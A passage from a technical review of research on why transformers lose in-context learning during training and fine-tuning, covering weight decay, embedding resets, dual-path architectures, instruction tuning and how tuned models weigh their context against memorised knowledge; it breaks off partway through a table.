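Ku and colleagues took their two questions from evolutionary biology. Some organisms can develop differently depending on their surroundings, which biologists call plasticity. The water flea *Daphnia* grows a protective helmet and a tail spine if it detects chemicals from predators, and saves the energy if it doesn't. Plasticity is useful when conditions change and the organism can detect the change, but a fixed trait may be better in constant conditions.

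Genetic assimilation is the process by which a trait that first develops only in response to the environment comes to develop without that trigger. In an experiment published in 1953, the biologist Conrad Waddington exposed fruit fly pupae to heat, which caused some of them to develop wings without a particular cross-vein. He bred only from those flies, and after enough generations, flies developed such wings without heat. Similarly, a network that at first needs its context to answer may later give the same answer from its weights.

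The comparison is useful for predicting which strategy the data will favour. Ku and colleagues claim only this, not that training and evolution work by the same mechanism. Plasticity also has ongoing disadvantages for an animal, while their Omniglot result suggests that ICL may have almost none for a transformer.

The fruit flies also illustrate only part of what people worry about in language models. Wings that develop without heat correspond to unprompted behaviour. A loss of steering would correspond to flies that had stopped responding to other signals, which the experiment doesn't show. Flip tests on the Omniglot networks did show a similar loss.

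Biologists have also proposed that plasticity speeds up evolution by keeping organisms alive in new conditions until a fixed trait evolves, which is called the Baldwin effect. Ku and colleagues ask whether early ICL might similarly help a network to memorise. It apparently didn't in the two-layer Omniglot network, where blocking the induction circuit hardly changed how quickly the memorised strategy developed.

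### Rare kinds of task

Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, study how much training tasks differ from the typical one, whereas the Zipf experiments varied how often items appear. A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values more often than a bell curve, which has light tails and almost never produces them.

They prove a limit on how badly an ideal learner can misidentify a task after seeing T examples. The main term is proportional to

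log(1/π) / T

where π is the probability density that the training distribution gives to that task. The learner therefore needs more examples for a kind of task that was rare in training. Under a bell curve, log(1/π) grows with the square of the distance from the typical task, and under a heavy-tailed Student's t-distribution it grows only with the logarithm of that distance. Leaving out constants, a task ten units away scores 100 under the bell curve and about 9 under a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a heavy-tailed case.

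However, a limited sample covers a heavy-tailed distribution poorly, so the network needs more training tasks before it generalises well. Azizian and Hasan found both effects when they trained transformers on linear regression. With unlimited training tasks, light tails gave the best results on typical tasks and heavy tails on unusual ones. With few training tasks, the advantage of heavy tails disappeared.

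They suggest that this trade-off explains why a moderate Zipf exponent helped ICL and a high one destroyed it. The connection seems loose, because a Zipf exponent of 2 concentrates training on a few characters, whereas heavy tails spread it over more unusual tasks. Their experiments also measure how well a network handles new tasks, not whether it loses the ability over time. The more useful conclusion is that a developer who wants a model to follow unusual requests should include enough of them in training to cover the range.

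### Examples that are worth reading

Developers sometimes fine-tune a language model with worked examples in each prompt, hoping to preserve its ability to learn from such examples. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of examples determines whether this works. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, mainly on translation from English into German, Hindi, Lithuanian and Tamil, with up to five example translations in each prompt.

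When the examples were chosen at random, the models used context steadily less as training went on. When a prompt contained a close paraphrase of the test sentence with its correct translation, they gained almost nothing from it and did worse than models fine-tuned without any examples. A random sentence rarely helps to translate another, so training had in effect taught the models not to use the examples.

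Choosing the most similar examples preserved ICL, but the models learned less of the task in their weights and did worse when the prompt contained nothing similar. They were also somewhat more likely to copy from an irrelevant example when Malu and colleagues shuffled the translations. A mixture gave the best results. Some prompts had random examples, some had similar ones, and some had one similar example among several random ones, so the model had to work out which to use.

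This is close to cue reliability in a realistic setting, but the main test of ICL was not a flip test. It paired the paraphrase with the correct translation, so a model could score well partly by already knowing the language.

### Longer contexts and stored knowledge

Helpful context in the training data may keep a model reading its context, but it may also reduce what the model stores in its weights. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) propose in *Information Abundance Paradox* that training puts less pressure on a model to store information that the context already supplies.

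The first experiment trained models of 20 to 750 million parameters on long books, varying only the context length, the amount of text a model can process at once, from 512 to about 32,000 tokens. When the models were then tested on short questions without extra documents, scores for general knowledge and language understanding rose with context length up to about 2,000 tokens and then fell, in models of every size.

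This fits the proposal, but the best training length was consistently about 15 to 32 times the average length of the test items, so models trained on very long passages may simply be less suited to short ones. The tests also never included context that conflicted with what the models had learned in training.

Uzunoglu and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments are more convincing, because they changed the relevance of the context while keeping its amount roughly constant. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions in law, health, economics and psychology. Each question came with eight single-sentence "documents" written by another AI model. At test time the documents supported the right answer, pointed towards a wrong one, or were absent. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the largest model, which has 14 billion parameters.

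| Fine-tuning | No documents | Supporting documents | Misleading documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5 | 85.4 | 36.9 |
| Questions only | 64.1 | 86.6 | 43.4 |
| Eight irrelevant documents | 64.7 | 86.3 | 43.0 |
| Four relevant, four irrelevant | 62.3 | 89.8 | 30.2 |
| Eight relevant documents | 58.4 | 89.8 | 28.5 |

Training with relevant documents made the model follow its context more, whether or not the context was right. When given no documents, the trained model scored lower than the original. Uzunoglu and colleagues call the extra reliance on context "context addiction". Part of this reliance is an advantage for someone who wants a model to obey its prompt. Training with irrelevant documents made the model better at resisting misleading context, much as random examples taught Malu and colleagues' models to ignore their prompts.

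The changes inside the models fit the division of roles between attention and feed-forward layers. Relevant documents shifted the training signal towards the attention layers. Three smaller models used supporting documents better, but were misled more often, when the researchers trained only the attention layers than when they trained only the feed-forward layers.

More context did not always make models rely on it more. In small networks trained on artificial tasks, additional worked examples increased reliance on context for operations on strings of bits or letters, but hardly at all for a simple cipher and not for digit-by-digit arithmetic. Uzunoglu and colleagues think reliance grows only when using the examples is easier than learning the rule, which is close to Ku and colleagues' account of learning difficulty.

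The amount of training needed to memorise answers may also explain why helpful context increased reliance here, while Singh and colleagues' networks eventually stopped using it. The Qwen3 models went through their training questions five times, and the test questions were new, so memorised answers were little use. The Omniglot networks met each character about a million times. Five passes are enough to train a model to use its documents, but they can't show whether it would keep using them after memorising the answers.

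## Regularisation and other ways to stop the loss

Varied training data can delay the loss of in-context learning (ICL), but developers don't always have varied data. If a company fine-tunes a chatbot on its own customer conversations, the same few requests will appear again and again. Turnbull and Simon kept their networks generalising by removing the higher-order statistics of the training tasks, but there is no obvious way to do that with conversations. Developers can instead change the training procedure or the network itself. The best-known change is L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights that language-model developers already use in a slightly different form.

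### Why a penalty can favour copying

L2 regularisation adds a term to the training loss:

total loss = L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

L(w) is the ordinary loss, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squares of the weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate η (the size of the training steps), each step becomes

w ← w − η∇L(w) − ηλw

The last term shrinks every weight by the same fraction at each step, so people also call the method weight decay. A weight stays large only if the ordinary loss keeps pushing it back up.

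Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why a penalty on large weights could favour a general rule. If a network can already label every training example correctly, either by copying or by memorising, it can still lower its loss by becoming more confident, which usually takes larger weights. The penalty grows with the weights, so training shifts towards the method that reaches the same confidence with smaller weights.

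Suppose, with invented numbers, that a copying circuit needs 100 units of squared weight however many characters there are, and each memorised label needs half a unit. Memorising 1,600 characters then takes 800 units, so the penalty is lower for copying. With only 100 characters, the penalty is lower for memorising, which takes just 50 units.

Varma and colleagues tested the idea on one-layer transformers that added numbers modulo 113. They trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorised, and others on enough correct sums to learn the general rule. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, but the generalising networks did not. The researchers suggest that the same mechanism protects in-context learning, but they didn't test this.

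### What the penalty did to ICL

Singh and colleagues added L2 regularisation to their 12-layer Omniglot network. As they increased its strength, the decline in ICL became gentler and eventually disappeared, at least for the length of their runs. At strengths above 0.0001, ICL began to fade again, and accuracy on the test of in-weights learning (IWL) never rose above zero. They interpret this as too much regularisation.

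At the regularisation strengths that preserved in-context learning, in-weights learning appeared and then faded, leaving the model with few or no memorised answers. This didn't matter on the training task, but it would be a serious problem for a chatbot, which has to know facts such as the capital of France.

The size of the cost is uncertain, because the IWL test probably understates how much a network has memorised.

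Singh and colleagues then applied the penalty to one part of the network at a time. Penalising only the attention layers didn't stop ICL from fading, but penalising only the feed-forward layers, or only the part that turns images into vectors, reduced the fading. These results make sense if the network stores its memorised labels mainly in those two parts. They also fit Nguyen and Reddy's finding that ICL faded when they penalised attention more heavily than the feed-forward part.

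Which part of a network to penalise will depend on where it stores its memorised answers. The two-layer network in *Strategy Coopetition* stored them in its attention layers. In a language model, a penalty on the feed-forward layers would affect factual knowledge that developers want to keep.

### The opposite of grokking

Singh and colleagues describe the loss of ICL as, in a sense, the opposite of grokking. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. Long after it reaches perfect training accuracy, it learns the general rule and gets new examples right too. The Omniglot networks started with the more general method and ended with memorised labels.

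According to Varma and colleagues, grokking happens when the general method needs smaller weights but takes longer to learn. On Omniglot, the network learned the general method first. Weight decay would then favour the general method in both cases, helping the grokking network reach it and the Omniglot network keep it.

This explanation is incomplete, because grokking sometimes happens without weight decay, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent is itself mildly biased towards efficient solutions. If so, that bias was too weak to preserve ICL in the unregularised Omniglot networks.

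Varma and colleagues also predicted and found a closer parallel to the loss of ICL, which they call "ungrokking". They took networks that had learned modular addition perfectly and continued training them on a small subset of the same sums. When the subset was below a critical size, accuracy on the remaining sums fell to nearly zero. The critical size was almost the same for every strength of weight decay they tried. Their theory predicts this, because stronger weight decay increases the penalty on both methods without changing which penalty is smaller.

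Stronger weight decay during fine-tuning may therefore not protect a chatbot's ability to follow instructions in its prompt. If ICL follows the same logic, memorising a narrow enough set of conversations will incur a smaller penalty than reading the prompt, and weight decay will then speed up the loss of that ability or do nothing to stop it.

The timing of weight decay may also matter. Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, gave a two-layer transformer a number from 0 to 15 and two symbols, each standing for a fixed reshuffling of those numbers. The network had to apply both reshufflings in turn. Ali trained it on 45 of the 64 possible pairs of symbols and tested it on the other 19.

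Without weight decay, the network got about 15% of the new pairs right, and very strong decay was often no better. Decay for only 5,000 steps in the middle of a 20,000-step run gave up to 93% accuracy, about as good as moderate decay throughout. The same decay during the first 5,000 steps gave only 15%.

Ali found no such window on modular arithmetic, and neither task tests in-context learning, so the result may be specific to this problem. But Singh and colleagues kept their penalty on for whole runs, so it is unclear whether a company could get the same benefit by adding a penalty only when fine-tuning starts.

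### Weight decay in large language models

Ordinary language-model training already includes weight decay. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a strength of 0.1 has become a kind of default. Developers usually apply it through AdamW, a training algorithm that makes its normal update and then subtracts the old weight multiplied by the learning rate and the decay strength. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a strength of 0.1, this removes 0.003% of a weight at each step. A weight that received no gradient from the loss would halve in about 23,000 steps.

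The evidence doesn't show that large models are protected. One reason is that the penalty strengths aren't comparable. Singh and colleagues added their penalty to the loss and trained with Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient. Adam therefore rescales the penalty too, so it shrinks some weights proportionally more than others. In AdamW, a later version of the algorithm, the penalty bypasses this rescaling, so a setting of 0.1 can't be compared with the 0.0001 at which ICL began to fade again on Omniglot.

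Weight decay may also serve a different purpose in large models. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, studied language models that see most of their training text only once. They found that weight decay lowered the loss by changing the effective size of the training steps, not by acting as a regulariser, and that it kept training stable when the computer stored numbers at low precision.

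The developers of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, found that weight decay improved their models only late in training. Singh and colleagues wondered whether this was when ICL would otherwise have faded, which would hint that weight decay protects it. D'Angelo and colleagues instead explain such late improvements by the size of the training steps, without reference to ICL.

Still, their result doesn't rule out an effect on ICL. The Omniglot networks were almost never trained on the same sequence twice either, yet they memorised the labels. Likewise, a language model can be trained on each document only once while the same fact appears in thousands of them.

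Han and colleagues trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay and found some regularising effect. In a 1-billion-parameter model, stronger decay narrowed the gap between the loss on training text and the loss on new text. Models with more decay than the default also performed better after fine-tuning on a range of tasks, which the researchers call greater plasticity. However, a model that is easy to retrain doesn't necessarily follow its prompt, and it might even pick up a company's habits from fine-tuning more readily.

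Their results also give a reason to worry about small models with very long training, which Singh and colleagues considered most at risk. With 20 training tokens per parameter, the weight decay that gave the lowest loss on new text was between 0.5 and 1.0. With 140 tokens per parameter, the default of 0.1 gave a lower loss than both of the larger values they tried. Developers who choose weight decay by the loss will therefore tend to use less of it in longer runs. Some may use none. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that 1-billion-parameter models gained nothing from weight decay in a single pass over 96 billion tokens, and learned faster without it.

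To find out whether weight decay protects ICL in language models, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models with several strengths of weight decay, including zero, and continue well past the usual length. They could run flip tests on copies saved during training, with separate tests for labels, facts and instructions. They would have to compare models at equal loss as well as at equal numbers of steps, since weight decay changes how quickly a model learns. They could also ask questions without any helpful context to measure how much stored knowledge is lost in exchange for the protection. Han and colleagues' models, which differ only in weight decay, would be a good place to start.

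### Resetting the token embeddings

*Dual Process Learning* tried to stop memorised associations from becoming established, to preserve the ability to handle unseen tokens, which the paper calls structural ICL. Similarly, a reader of "the gluck is wug" can tell that "gluck" is a noun without knowing what it means.

In one test, Pythia, an open language model with 1.4 billion parameters, had to complete a syllogism: all X are Y, all Y are Z, therefore all X are what? Accuracy became nearly perfect during training when X was an ordinary letter, but when X was an unseen token, it rose early and then fell below chance.

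Raising weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 did little or nothing to solve this problem in a small network trained on an artificial grammar task, probably because the network had come to depend on information stored in its token embeddings. After ordinary training, the embeddings of nouns and adjectives formed separate clusters, far from the random vector that an unseen token starts with.

The remedy is active forgetting, which replaces all the token embeddings with random ones at regular intervals. The researchers took it from earlier work on adapting models to new languages and used it every 1,000 steps in the grammar task. The network could no longer rely on remembering which tokens were nouns, so it had to work this out from the sentence, and it became nearly perfect on unseen tokens. The drawback was that it could no longer memorise anything in its embeddings.

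Temporary forgetting is a compromise in which the resets stop after a certain number of steps and training continues normally. The researchers tried this with a four-layer network on a version of the Omniglot task that used tokens instead of images, resetting the embeddings every 1,000 steps for the first 8,000. The network kept structural ICL and still used memorised labels for common tokens about 90% as much as an ordinarily trained one. Stopping the resets too soon preserved structural ICL only some of the time.

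They also adapted the method to fine-tuning. They trained GPT-2 large, which has about 770 million parameters, on Wikipedia sentences for 2,000 steps. At each step they replaced about 10% of the tokens with random vectors, and afterwards restored the original embeddings. Accuracy on syllogisms with an unseen token rose from 2% to 92.7%, while accuracy with ordinary letters barely changed, from 93.3% to 92.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same text didn't help with unseen tokens.

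The effect is large and appears in a real language model, but only on a single simple task. Standard language-model training has no step comparable to the resets, and the researchers leave open whether resets would work in large-scale pretraining.

Even if these methods work, they might not help with steering. Temporary forgetting is meant to produce a network that uses context for rare tokens and memory for common ones. In the grammar task, when a common word's memorised type conflicted with its use in the sentence, the network could still rely on memory. System prompts consist mostly of common words, so a model could handle every unfamiliar name correctly and still fail to follow an instruction that conflicts with its training.

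### Separate spaces for context and memory

In *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the network instead of the training. They examined the vectors that transformers trained on Omniglot produce for the query image. In networks that had memorised well, the vectors clustered by character but didn't reflect the labels in the context. In networks that were good at ICL, the vectors shifted with the context's labels, but the characters were mixed together. The researchers concluded that the two kinds of information were competing for the same space.

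Their design, CoQE, therefore has two paths. One encodes each image on its own, and the other reads the labelled examples in the context. The output is an inner product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results:

score = ⟨ω(context), φ(query)⟩

The network stores one vector ω for each label. If a label appears in the context, the network replaces its stored vector with one computed from the context. For example, if the context pairs character X with 0, the network computes a new vector for 0, and another drawing of X should match it. If nothing in the context matches, the network can use the stored vectors.

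The researchers trained each network on five mixtures of data that differed in how often the context was useful and how common each character was. The table gives the average accuracy across the five.

| Network | Parameters | ICL | IWL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.9 million | 64.4% | 47.3% |
| Transformer with L2 regularisation | 0.9 million | 63.2% | 53.2% |
| Transformer with temporary forgetting | 0.9 million | 50.5% | 39.7% |
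| Transformer with a larger image encoder | 2.0 million | 50.3% | 88.5% |
| CoQE, smaller | 1.0 million | 88.7% | 79.2% |
| CoQE, larger | 2.0 million | 90.7% | 86.7% |

The larger CoQE network was good at both in-context learning (ICL) and in-weights learning (IWL), and memorised almost as well as the transformer of the same size. Separating the two paths wasn't enough, because during training the vectors computed from the context tended to become copies of the stored ones, and ICL disappeared. The researchers prevented this by adding random noise to the scores. Without the noise, one CoQE network scored 55.1% on ICL, close to guessing, and 99.6% on IWL. With it, the scores were 91.2% on ICL and 89.3% on IWL. Noise alone didn't help an ordinary transformer, so the method seems to need both the noise and the separate paths.

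The comparison is also unfair to L2 regularisation. These networks trained for 100,000 steps, far fewer than Singh and colleagues' networks, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that regularisation may need very long training to take effect. The training was also too short to show whether CoQE would keep ICL over millions of steps.

They also adapted the design to GPT-2 and fine-tuned it for 300 steps on short arithmetic problems. Some of the test sums used letters, such as L + Y = E, so the answer had to come from the prompt. CoQE did substantially better than ordinary fine-tuning on the letter sums, and every method remained nearly perfect on sums with numbers.

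CoQE would be hard to use in a chatbot. It requires a clear division between the context and the query, and the theory covers only single-value answers. In a conversation, each answer becomes part of the context for the next one, and a user's message can contain both a question and the information needed to answer it. Ordinary transformers have no such division, so developers would have to build it in.

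### Stopping before the ability fades

The only effective way Singh and colleagues found to keep both in-context learning and in-weights learning in an ordinary transformer was to stop training at the right time. A developer can test each checkpoint and keep the one with the best balance of the two.

If training stops early, the model misses whatever it would have learned afterwards, and its loss may still be falling at that point. The missed learning may be small for a company that fine-tunes a model for a few hours, but it could be large for a developer that has paid for months of pretraining.

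Language-model developers already run tests of this kind, so the procedure would be easy to adopt. Choosing the test is harder, because a model can do well on many benchmarks largely from memory, and on Omniglot a decline showed up on the flip test but not on the standard ICL test. A company that wants its model to follow its system prompt would need to run flip tests on the prompt's instructions.

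Early stopping also does not remove the cause of the decline, so the decline can continue if the company later resumes fine-tuning on the same kind of conversations.

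## What fine-tuning does to context reliance in large language models

Little evidence shows how a large language model's reliance on context changes during pretraining. Scores rose in Kapl and colleagues' tests, and Pythia became worse at handling unseen tokens, but neither result comes from a flip test, so neither shows whether the models came to follow their context more or less when it conflicted with their weights. A model that gets better at translating a word after ten examples may be using the examples better, or it may just have learned more words.

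Fine-tuning runs are much shorter, and researchers have tested context reliance there more directly. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* tests the simplest case, a memorised fact, by fine-tuning Gemini Nano 1, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters, on eight questions about where a person lives. Half used real names and cities and half used invented ones. One question taught the model that Kaitlyn lives in Kingston. The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt saying that Kaitlyn lives in Kjheergg, an imaginary city, and asked again.

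The original model always gave the city in the prompt. The fine-tuned model sometimes gave the memorised one, and even when it didn't, it assigned that city a higher probability than the original model had. This flip test used a real language model, but a tiny one, and the researchers deliberately trained it to memorise those answers. It would be more worrying if ordinary fine-tuning made a model follow its context less on subjects the training never covered.

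### A rise and fall during instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on instructions paired with good answers. Many of the instructions come with a text to work on, so one would expect the training to make a model rely more on its context. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Context-Parametric Inversion* on Llama 2, Mistral and Pythia models with about 7 billion parameters each. They trained the models on three public instruction collections, Alpaca, TULU and UltraChat, for up to two passes through the data, and tested them every 50 steps.

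Their main tests set the context against something the model already knew:

- Biographies of 500 real people, in which a program had swapped details such as names and achievements.
- 400 questions about invented passages. In one, an earthquake in 2030 has made Afghanistan move its capital from Kabul to Herat.
- Famous quotations that the model has to end differently. For example, the prompt asks for a phrase ending in "heavy" and then supplies "Absence makes the heart grow".

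Llama 2's context reliance rose from 30% to 60% early in training on TULU, then fell to about 35%. On the invented passages it rose from 40% to almost 90%, and on the quotations from 40% to 70%, before declining on both. Goyal and colleagues call this pattern context-parametric inversion ("parametric" means stored in the weights). They found it in the other models and collections too, and it appeared whether they trained all of Llama 2's weights or only a small added set.

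Meanwhile, the average score on four standard benchmarks kept rising. One of them was SQuAD, a reading test in which every answer is in a passage. Because SQuAD's passages agree with the facts, a model can do well even on this test while relying less on its context. Singh and colleagues had worried about this kind of unnoticed loss.

In that run, Llama 2 relied on its context slightly more after instruction tuning than before it. Its reliance rose early in training, then fell most of the way back. Stopping earlier would have produced a model that followed its context much more often but had lower benchmark scores.

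### The examples that cause the fall

Context reliance usually peaked well before the end of the first pass through the training data, so seeing the same examples too often did not cause the decline. Goyal and colleagues tested three other explanations, mostly on Llama 2 and Alpaca.

The researchers tested whether the model was memorising facts that contradicted the test passages, as Gemini Nano had memorised Kaitlyn's city. They removed the Alpaca examples that mention a country or its capital, about 5% of the total, and tested the model on passages with false capitals. Context reliance still rose and fell, so the change extended to facts that weren't in the fine-tuning data.

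A shortage of training examples that require context doesn't seem to explain the decline either. The decline still occurred after training on only the Alpaca examples that come with a separate text, about 30% of the total, and after training on SQuAD, where the passage contains every answer word for word.

The explanation that held up was redundant context. To answer which instrument Emmy played, a model needs the passage describing how much Emmy loved playing the violin. If the passage is about Einstein instead, the model may already know the answer. Context can also become redundant partway through an answer. Suppose the context names a country and the instruction asks for its five top goalscorers. During training the model sees the correct answer up to the current word, so after the first player's name it can work out the country and recall the other players.

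To find such examples, the researchers removed the context and measured how well the model could still predict the answer. They then dropped the quarter of the examples with the most predictable answers. Fine-tuning on the rest barely reduced context reliance for Alpaca and didn't reduce it at all for SQuAD. However, the filtered Alpaca data gave lower benchmark scores than the full set.

In the Omniglot experiments, too, the context always agreed with what the weights could supply. But in fine-tuning, only some of the examples are like this, and the model has memorised the facts beforehand.

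### Why the decline comes second

If redundant examples are in the data from the start, it isn't obvious why context reliance should rise first. Goyal and colleagues explain the order with a transformer that has one layer and one attention head. Its input is a context token c, a subject s and a relation r, such as "Bangkok, Thailand, capital". The output at the last token is

output = σ_c u(c) + σ_s u(s) + σ_r u(r)

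Here σ is a token's attention share, and u is how strongly its value supports each possible answer. If the model learned the fact in pretraining, "Thailand" already supports "Bangkok" more strongly than the context token does. If the fact is new, only the context token supports the right answer.

A training example's effect on the output is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 0.1 for new facts and 0.8 for known ones. The new facts then have an effect of 0.9 and the known ones 0.2, so training shifts attention towards the context. Once p reaches 0.95 for the new facts, their effect is only 0.05. If p is still 0.8 for the known facts, they now have the larger effect, and training shifts attention towards the subject because that makes their answers more probable.

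In this model, all context tokens have something in common, as do all subject tokens, so a shift in attention learned on some facts carries over to others. That would explain why removing the capitals from Alpaca made no difference.

The proof covers only the first two training steps, for a suitable learning rate, with the value weights frozen. It shows that this reversal can happen, but not that it must in a deep network. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama on Alpaca, its average attention to the context did rise and then fall, but they don't claim that this caused the change in its answers.

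In the same model, adding questions that require pure recall to the training data strengthens the pull towards the subject. If training can also change the value weights, the network starts to memorise the answers to the new facts, which gradually makes their context redundant too. This resembles the gated model, where stored answers take over once they become reliable.

### Remedies that help on some tests

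Filtering isn't always practical, because many instruction collections don't separate the context from the request. Goyal and colleagues therefore tried adding training examples in which the context contradicts what the model knows, such as a passage that gives Thailand's capital as Chiang Mai. Adding one of these for every ten Alpaca examples clearly improved context reliance on the biographies, which resemble the added data, but not on the quotations, and accuracy on SQuAD dropped from 76% to 62%. With TULU they added only one for every hundred, which avoided the drop on SQuAD but did little to stop the decline in context reliance.

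In another experiment, training only the weights that compute queries and keys, and not the value weights or feed-forward layers, helped on the invented passages but not on the biographies or the quotations. This method can also lower benchmark scores.

The failure on the quotations matters most for steering, because that test is the closest of the three to following an instruction. Training the model to rely on documents over what it had memorized didn't teach it to follow a request that went against a familiar phrase.

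Developers can also choose how many training examples include context. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one on instructions with relevant supporting text and one on instructions without it. They tested both versions with context. The table gives each version's accuracy on a set of questions whose context contradicts common knowledge, and its average across all 11 tests.

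| Model | Conflict test, trained without context | Conflict test, trained with context | All tests, trained without context | All tests, trained with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 54.1 | 75.1 | 52.9 | 59.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 60.7 | 72.3 | 57.7 | 61.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 58.2 | 71.0 | 60.2 | 66.5 |

Training with context made a large difference when the context conflicted with the weights. Models trained with context also attended more to the supporting text. It received more attention than any other part of the input for 61% of the words in their answers, compared with 24% for models trained without context.

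However, the models trained with context had weaker recall when questions came without any. Among models trained on false facts, those trained without supporting text memorised the facts more thoroughly and forgot more of what they had learned before. This fits Uzunoglu and colleagues' proposal that training does less to make a model store what its context already supplies.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the decline on SQuAD, where every example had context. Lee and colleagues compared two kinds of finished model, while Goyal and colleagues compared a model with its own earlier peak in context reliance. Training with context could leave a model more reliant on its context than training without it would, but still less reliant than it was partway through training.

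For a single model, a training mixture in which half the examples included context gave the best balance. Keeping two models and choosing between them based on whether a question came with context did slightly better, averaging 56.7 against 55.6. That rule would be of little use for a chatbot with a system prompt, since every question it receives comes with some context.

### Erased or suppressed

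When a fine-tuned model uses its context less, fine-tuning may have erased its ability to use context, or left that ability in the weights but unused. Developers would much prefer the second, because they might be able to get the model to use its context again without retraining.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, found good evidence of suppression. They tested eight open models from five families, comparing each base model with the version its developers had tuned as an assistant. They hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in a long, unrelated text, then asked the model about it. They scored recall as the share of the sentence's keywords that appeared in the answer, averaged over 400 combinations of text length and sentence position.

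Assistants normally receive their input in a chat template, which marks the user's words and the assistant's. Most of the tuned models had lower recall than their base versions when the template was used. Removing it eliminated most of the loss, and some tuned models then outperformed their base versions. Llama 2 13B Chat scored 92.1% with the template and 95.8% without. The largest gap was in a model that can read about 32,000 tokens, which scored 84.7% with the template and 99.3% without.

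The weights are identical in both conditions, so fine-tuning can't have erased the ability to find the sentence. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to rely less on text marked as the user's. In the attention heads they examined, the template shifted attention away from the user's words and towards the assistant's. When they shifted attention back to the user's words, Llama 2 13B Chat recovered a little under half of the performance it had lost, but its score on a reading test that requires arithmetic fell slightly.

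They also developed a remedy that keeps the template. During fine-tuning, they added a special token to the instructions whose answers depended heavily on the user's text. These instructions made up 10% to 23% of three public collections. At test time, they added the same token to make the model rely on the text. Scores on SQuAD improved for all nine combinations of model and training data, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. Recall of the hidden sentence improved in most cases, sometimes by a lot. For Llama 2 7B trained on one collection of chatbot conversations, it rose from 34% to 70%, though a general measure of answer quality fell from 6.5 to 5.7.

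However, the suppression that Wang and colleagues found may not be what makes a model reject a false claim in its context. Their test was whether the model could find the sentence about the sandwich in Dolores Park, and nothing in the model's weights contradicts that sentence.

### The same heads with different strengths

In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) examined what happens inside models when the context contradicts what they learned in training. They compared base and tuned versions of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, using two kinds of false context. One was a single sentence, such as a statement that Lionel Messi plays basketball. The other was a short passage making the same claim with supporting details, such as that Messi was drafted into the NBA. The table gives context reliance for each.

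| Model | Single sentence, base | Single sentence, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Tuning made all three models much less likely to accept the single sentence but made little difference with the passage. The researchers used plain text without a chat template, so this effect doesn't depend on the template's markers, unlike the loss of recall in Wang and colleagues' tests.

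Next they looked for the attention heads that most affect which of the two answers the model gives. They estimated how far a small change in each head's output would shift the model from "football" to "basketball" or back, and ranked the heads by the size of that effect. On the single sentences, eight or nine of the ten most influential heads were the same before and after tuning, while two random sets of ten would rarely share more than one.

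To check that these heads affect the answer, the researchers took the five that most favoured the context and replaced each one's output with its average value. This reduced context reliance in the base models by 31 to 83 percentage points, while doing the same to five random heads from the later layers hardly changed it. The effect was smaller in the tuned models, which had less context reliance to lose. Strengthening the heads that favour the context increased context reliance in both base and tuned models.

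Tuning therefore seems to have changed how strongly the existing heads act, without replacing them. The connections between components changed more than the heads did, particularly in Qwen, where the overlap between the most important connections was only 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. The evidence is also narrow, because the models are small and about 70% of the questions for Llama and Qwen concerned which sport an athlete plays. But as in Wang and colleagues' results, the machinery for using context survived the tuning.

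### When tuning does erase the ability

In the simplified transformer that Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026) analysed in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, fine-tuning can remove in-context learning altogether rather than just suppress it. The model uses linear attention, which leaves out the exponential in the usual formula and so allows exact solutions. The task is again linear regression, in which the model must infer a hidden list w from inputs x and outputs y.

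After pretraining on many tasks, and if the entries of x are independent with equal spread, the model's prediction for a new input x is roughly

ŷ = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

The query and key weights compute xᵢ · x, which measures how well each example matches the new input. The value weights supply yᵢ. With no examples in the prompt, the model can only predict zero. A developer who wants good answers without examples might therefore fine-tune it on one task, w₀.

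If fine-tuning can change all the attention weights, the best solution stores w₀ in the value weights and stops comparing inputs, so every position in the prompt gets the same weight. Without examples, the model correctly answers w₀ · x. If the prompt includes worked examples, the model averages its stored prediction over their inputs as well as x, which pulls the answer towards zero and makes it worse, even on the task the model was tuned for.

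If fine-tuning can change only the value weights, the matching stays intact. The next table shows the resulting errors for inputs with five dimensions, on a scale where 0 is the best possible and 1 is the error from always predicting zero. In the opposite task, −w₀, every answer has the reverse sign.

| Training | No examples, tuned task | Many examples, tuned task | Many examples, opposite task |
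|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All attention weights tuned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
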